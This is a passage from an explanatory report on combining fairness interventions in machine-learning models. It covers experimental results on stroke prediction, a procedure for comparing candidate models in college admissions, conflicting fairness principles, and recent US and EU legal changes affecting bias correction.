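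They first used synthetic patient records. Each dataset had one bias that one of the techniques should correct, such as wrong labels near the cutoff, which massaging should fix. They then used real records of 11,160 Americans with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to predict who would have a stroke within two years. They trained the models on patients from six states and tested them on 2,383 patients from five others, where a larger share of patients were black.

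The table shows the average change from the baseline. A positive change in a gap means that the intervention made it wider.

| | Synthetic, single | Synthetic, combined | Stroke, single | Stroke, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap, points | −1.8 | −3.3 | +7.2 | +16.3 |
| Selection gap, points | −1.5 | −2.9 | +6.1 | +15.9 |
| Accuracy, points | −0.4 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| AUC | −0.001 | −0.013 | −0.011 | −0.048 |

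On the synthetic data, combining techniques nearly doubled the fairness gain but increased the accuracy loss almost sixfold. On the stroke data, single techniques on average widened both the equalized odds gap and the selection gap, and combinations widened them more than twice as much. Single techniques narrowed the equalized odds gap in 22.3% of runs and the selection gap in 27.4%, while combinations narrowed each in 26.2%. All of these rates are well below the roughly 50% expected from a technique that shifted the gaps at random.

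The contrast probably reflects how well the techniques suited the data. The researchers knew which biases the synthetic records contained and had a technique to match. Nobody knows which biases the stroke records contain, and correcting for a bias that isn't there can introduce one.

Some combinations did well. With a random forest, reweighing followed by a group-balanced ensemble cut the equalized odds gap from 6.3 points to 1.4 and the selection gap from 3.2 to 1.2. The ensemble trains several models on samples that represent each group equally. AUC fell from 0.824 to 0.813. But the ensemble alone also cut the selection gap to 1.2 points. Adding a reject-option step to the pair cut the selection gap further, to 0.6 points, but slightly widened the equalized odds gap, to 1.8.

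The type of model affected the equalized odds gap more than most interventions did. Without intervention, the gap was 36.0 points for LightGBM, which had the highest AUC (0.826), and 6.3 points for the random forest, whose AUC was 0.002 lower. The largest improvement came from a combination that cut a decision tree's gap from 100 points to 30.8, but this was still nearly five times the untreated random forest's gap, and the decision tree's AUC was lower.

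These figures need some caution. On the usual definition, an equalized odds gap of 100 points means that the true positive rate or the false positive rate was 0% in one subgroup and 100% in another. Two races and two sexes make four subgroups, which would average about 600 test patients each, so such a gap is hard to explain unless the calculation included a much smaller subgroup. Some published changes also don't match their baselines. For one combination, a support vector machine's equalized odds gap reportedly fell by 36.2 points, but the baseline of 17.4 and the result of 13.8 give a fall of 3.6. Souligne and colleagues don't report how much the gaps vary when they retrain a model without changing anything else.

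### Why the effects don't add up

One reason the gains from two methods may not add up is that both may correct the same gap. Suppose the men's selection rate is 25 points higher than the women's, and each method narrows the gap by 15 points on its own. If the second method is designed to stop at parity, the pair removes 25 points instead of 30. If it makes a fixed 15-point correction, the women's rate ends up five points above the men's.

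A later step can also override an earlier one. If the college reweighs its training data and then sets separate cutoffs to admit 21 men and 14 women, its selection rates are the same as with the cutoffs alone. Reweighing can then change only how applicants rank within each sex, and so which 21 men and 14 women get in. Reweighing may still be worth doing if it improves the ranking, but the benefit won't appear in the gap in selection rates.

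Finally, an earlier step can remove the cases that a later one would change. Long and colleagues found that many models that aim for fairness give most people scores close to 0 or 1. The reject option then has few borderline cases to change. In the experiment by Ghai and colleagues, the chain that appeared most often in the top-ten lists ended with the reject option. Replacing that last step with equalized odds processing gave the chain that appeared most often in the bottom-ten lists.

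*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which researchers trained a model with an in-processing method until its gap fell below a set limit, then switched to post-processing. On data from Brazil's college entrance exam and on American income data, the combination's results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone, though it sometimes did slightly better than both. A developer already using the better method would therefore usually gain nothing by adding the other.

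### A procedure for comparing candidates

A college that wants to choose between methods, or chains of methods, can compare them in five steps.

1. Fix the number of places, and move each candidate's cutoffs until it fills exactly that number.
2. Report each group's selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate before and after the intervention, as well as the gaps.
3. Run every candidate on the same applicants, count who gains and who loses, and calculate the overlap for each pair of candidates.
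4. Repeat the counts for intersectional subgroups, with the number of people in each and a margin of error.
5. Retrain the baseline and each candidate several times with different random seeds and data samples, and compare every difference from the earlier steps with the differences between these reruns.

The order matters, because group rates and overlap both depend on how many people each candidate accepts.

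Rerunning each method shows how much overlap to expect when the only change is retraining. Suppose two runs of method A overlap by 80%, and so do two runs of method B. If A and B overlap by 75%, choosing between them changes who gets in only slightly more than retraining does. If they overlap by 30%, the choice changes who gets in far more than retraining does, and the college should find out who each method favours.

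The college should also choose a method using one set of applicants and check it on another. The twelve techniques in FairSelect, with at most one used at each stage, allow 4 × 6 × 5 = 120 configurations for each type of model. The best of the 120 will look better than it is, because its top score is partly luck.

In the college example, only Route C, with 21 men and 14 women, fills exactly 35 places at equal selection rates. The first two steps therefore determine how many men and women get in, and the other three help the college decide which applicants to admit.

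With 45 places, the college could choose Route B, which keeps all 27 men and accepts 18 women. Compared with Route C, it admits six more men and four more women. Four of those six men would pass the course, based on the earlier equalized odds figures. If two of the four women would also pass, Route B gives the college six more students who pass and four more who fail. Whether that is better depends on how much a failed year harms a student and what else the college could do with the money, neither of which a fairness score measures.

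### Principles that can disagree

People choosing between such outcomes might want equal rates, the greatest gain for the worst-off group, no loss for any group, or as few changed decisions as possible. Suppose the college can pay for up to 42 places and has four candidate models that all keep the baseline's ranking within each sex. The college would then choose a different model for each aim.

| | Men accepted, of 60 | Women accepted, of 40 | Places filled | Decisions changed | Best by |
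|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 21 (35%) | 14 (35%) | 35 | 12 | Equal rates |
| Model 2 | 26 (43%) | 16 (40%) | 42 | 9 | Greatest gain for the worst-off |
| Model 3 | 27 (45%) | 14 (35%) | 41 | 6 | No group harmed |
| Model 4 | 25 (42%) | 10 (25%) | 35 | 4 | Fewest decisions changed |

Models 1 and 3 accept the same 14 women. The only difference is that Model 1 rejects six men whom Model 3 accepts. Anyone who prefers Model 1 for its equal rates therefore faces the levelling-down objection. A college that can't afford six more places has a better reason to prefer Model 1.

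The model with the most equal rates is not the one that helps the worst-off group most here, but only because the models fill different numbers of places. If the total is fixed, the lowest group rate is highest when the rates are equal, since raising one group above the common rate takes places from the other. With 42 places, the college could accept 25 men (42%) and 17 women (43%), which would make the rates more equal and the lowest rate higher than under Model 2.

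The rule that no group may lose is the most appealing of the four when one person can gain without anyone else losing, as with a correct diagnosis. MirrorFairU, the variant that Chen and colleagues applied only to disadvantaged groups, follows this rule. But with only 35 places, the college could not change anything under this rule, because each extra woman would take a man's place. Applying the rule also means assuming that the men were entitled to the places they got under the baseline. If the records undervalue women, some men got those places because of that bias.

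Ghai and colleagues describe two views, based on different aims. If the aim is a model that fits the data, interventions that raise a group's error rate are counterproductive, and helping one group at another's expense is, in their words, "self-defeating and unethical". If the aim is to correct past injustice, lost accuracy matters less, because the outcomes used to measure it are biased. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts, since two people with the same values can choose different models if one thinks the records are accurate and the other thinks they undervalue women.

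The principle of changing as few decisions as possible needs a target, such as a maximum gap, because without one it would always lead to the baseline. With full parity as the target and no limit on places, Route B changes the fewest decisions, at 10, compared with 12 for Route C and 15 for Route A. If men had been the smaller group, levelling down would have changed the fewest, as the proof by Di Gennaro and colleagues implies.

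### The less discriminatory alternative in American law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment (deciding by a protected attribute such as race) from disparate impact (using a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient business need). Even a rule that serves a real need can be unlawful if the organisation could have met that need with a less discriminatory alternative.

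*The Fair Lending Model* (2026) studied how lenders and their advisers test models and found that many look for such an alternative when a model shows a disparity. A few train thousands of candidates and pick the fairest one within a performance tolerance of 1% to 2%. Participants complained that regulators had never specified how to run these tests.

Such a search can fail to show who gains. The hypothetical lender's stricter model approves fewer men, while its looser model approves more women. Both would pass a tolerance of two percentage points of accuracy, and comparing their selection gaps wouldn't distinguish them either.

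The legal standard is also vague. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), courts and regulators have variously required an alternative to be "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or able to serve the same purpose. Both of the lender's alternatives would fail the first wording, because they make four more errors than the baseline, but they might pass the other two.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) argues that no purely numerical definition can work and that the law has to rely on what is reasonable. One reason is that once the outcomes are known, anyone can construct a model that fits them well and has a small gap between groups, but the lender couldn't have found it beforehand. The paper also identifies mathematical and computational limits on the search for alternatives, but considers them weak, so a lender can't easily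 justify not searching by saying that it's impossible.

A search also needs a stopping point, since one more model might always be fairer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes that a firm keep training models only while the expected reduction in disparity justifies the effort. If every model comes from the same random training process, the chance that the next one has the smallest disparity so far is 1/(n + 1) after n models, or 1% after 99 models.

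### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Since 2025, the federal government has been abandoning disparate impact, a change the National Consumer Law Center is helping to challenge in court. The center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* reports that an executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, the civil rights law for organisations that receive federal money, according to NAA's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

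Lenders face the largest change. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removes the "effects test", the disparate-impact standard in credit regulation since 1977. The rule also states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Its effective date was 21 July 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

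On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the CFPB's rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such case.

Housing law is less settled. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to remove its disparate-impact regulations and leave the question to the courts. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* notes. An agency can't overturn that ruling. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* also names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules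 of their own that banks must still follow.

A national lender therefore still has legal reasons to look for less discriminatory models, even though federal credit regulators no longer require it. The CFPB's summary of its rule does not forbid looking for them.

### Limits on separate cutoffs

The ban on disparate treatment still restricts the simplest fairness intervention, which is to set different cutoffs for different groups. A lender that sets one cutoff for men and another for women decides partly by sex, which fair lending law forbids. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into employment law, also explicitly prohibits employers from using different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin on employment-related tests.

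The CFPB's new rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer credit on special terms to groups that have had trouble getting it. Lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. A lender therefore can't use a programme for women to follow Route B, approving more women while leaving decisions about men unchanged.

Reweighing, fairness penalties and searches among many models avoid the most obvious form of disparate treatment, because the finished model doesn't need an applicant's sex as an input. They are also the most likely to reorder people within each group. The law thus steers American lenders and employers away from methods with easily predicted effects on individuals and towards methods that need the full comparison, with reruns, but it doesn't require them to make that comparison.

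### Sensitive data in the European Union

European organisations need a legal basis even to hold the data that fairness interventions require. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. A college could therefore compare men and women fairly easily, but it would need an exception to compare ethnic groups.

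The EU's AI Act of 2024 created such an exception for companies that provide high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 2026, extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems. They may process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination.

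The conditions are strict. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must secure the data, control and document access, and keep the data from other parties. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

To compare methods under these conditions, a college would have to finish its subgroup counts and reruns before deleting the records. The ban on access by other parties also appears to stop it from giving the records to an outside auditor. Separate cutoffs by ethnicity would be hard to reconcile with the deletion rule, because the college would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the cutoffs. The exception covers only the use of data, and equality law governs whether a college may treat applicants differently because of their ethnicity.

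The new article permits organisations outside the high-risk category to correct bias but does not require them to. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias in their data and correct it, but the 2026 regulation postponed that duty until 2 December 2027 for uses such as admissions, hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
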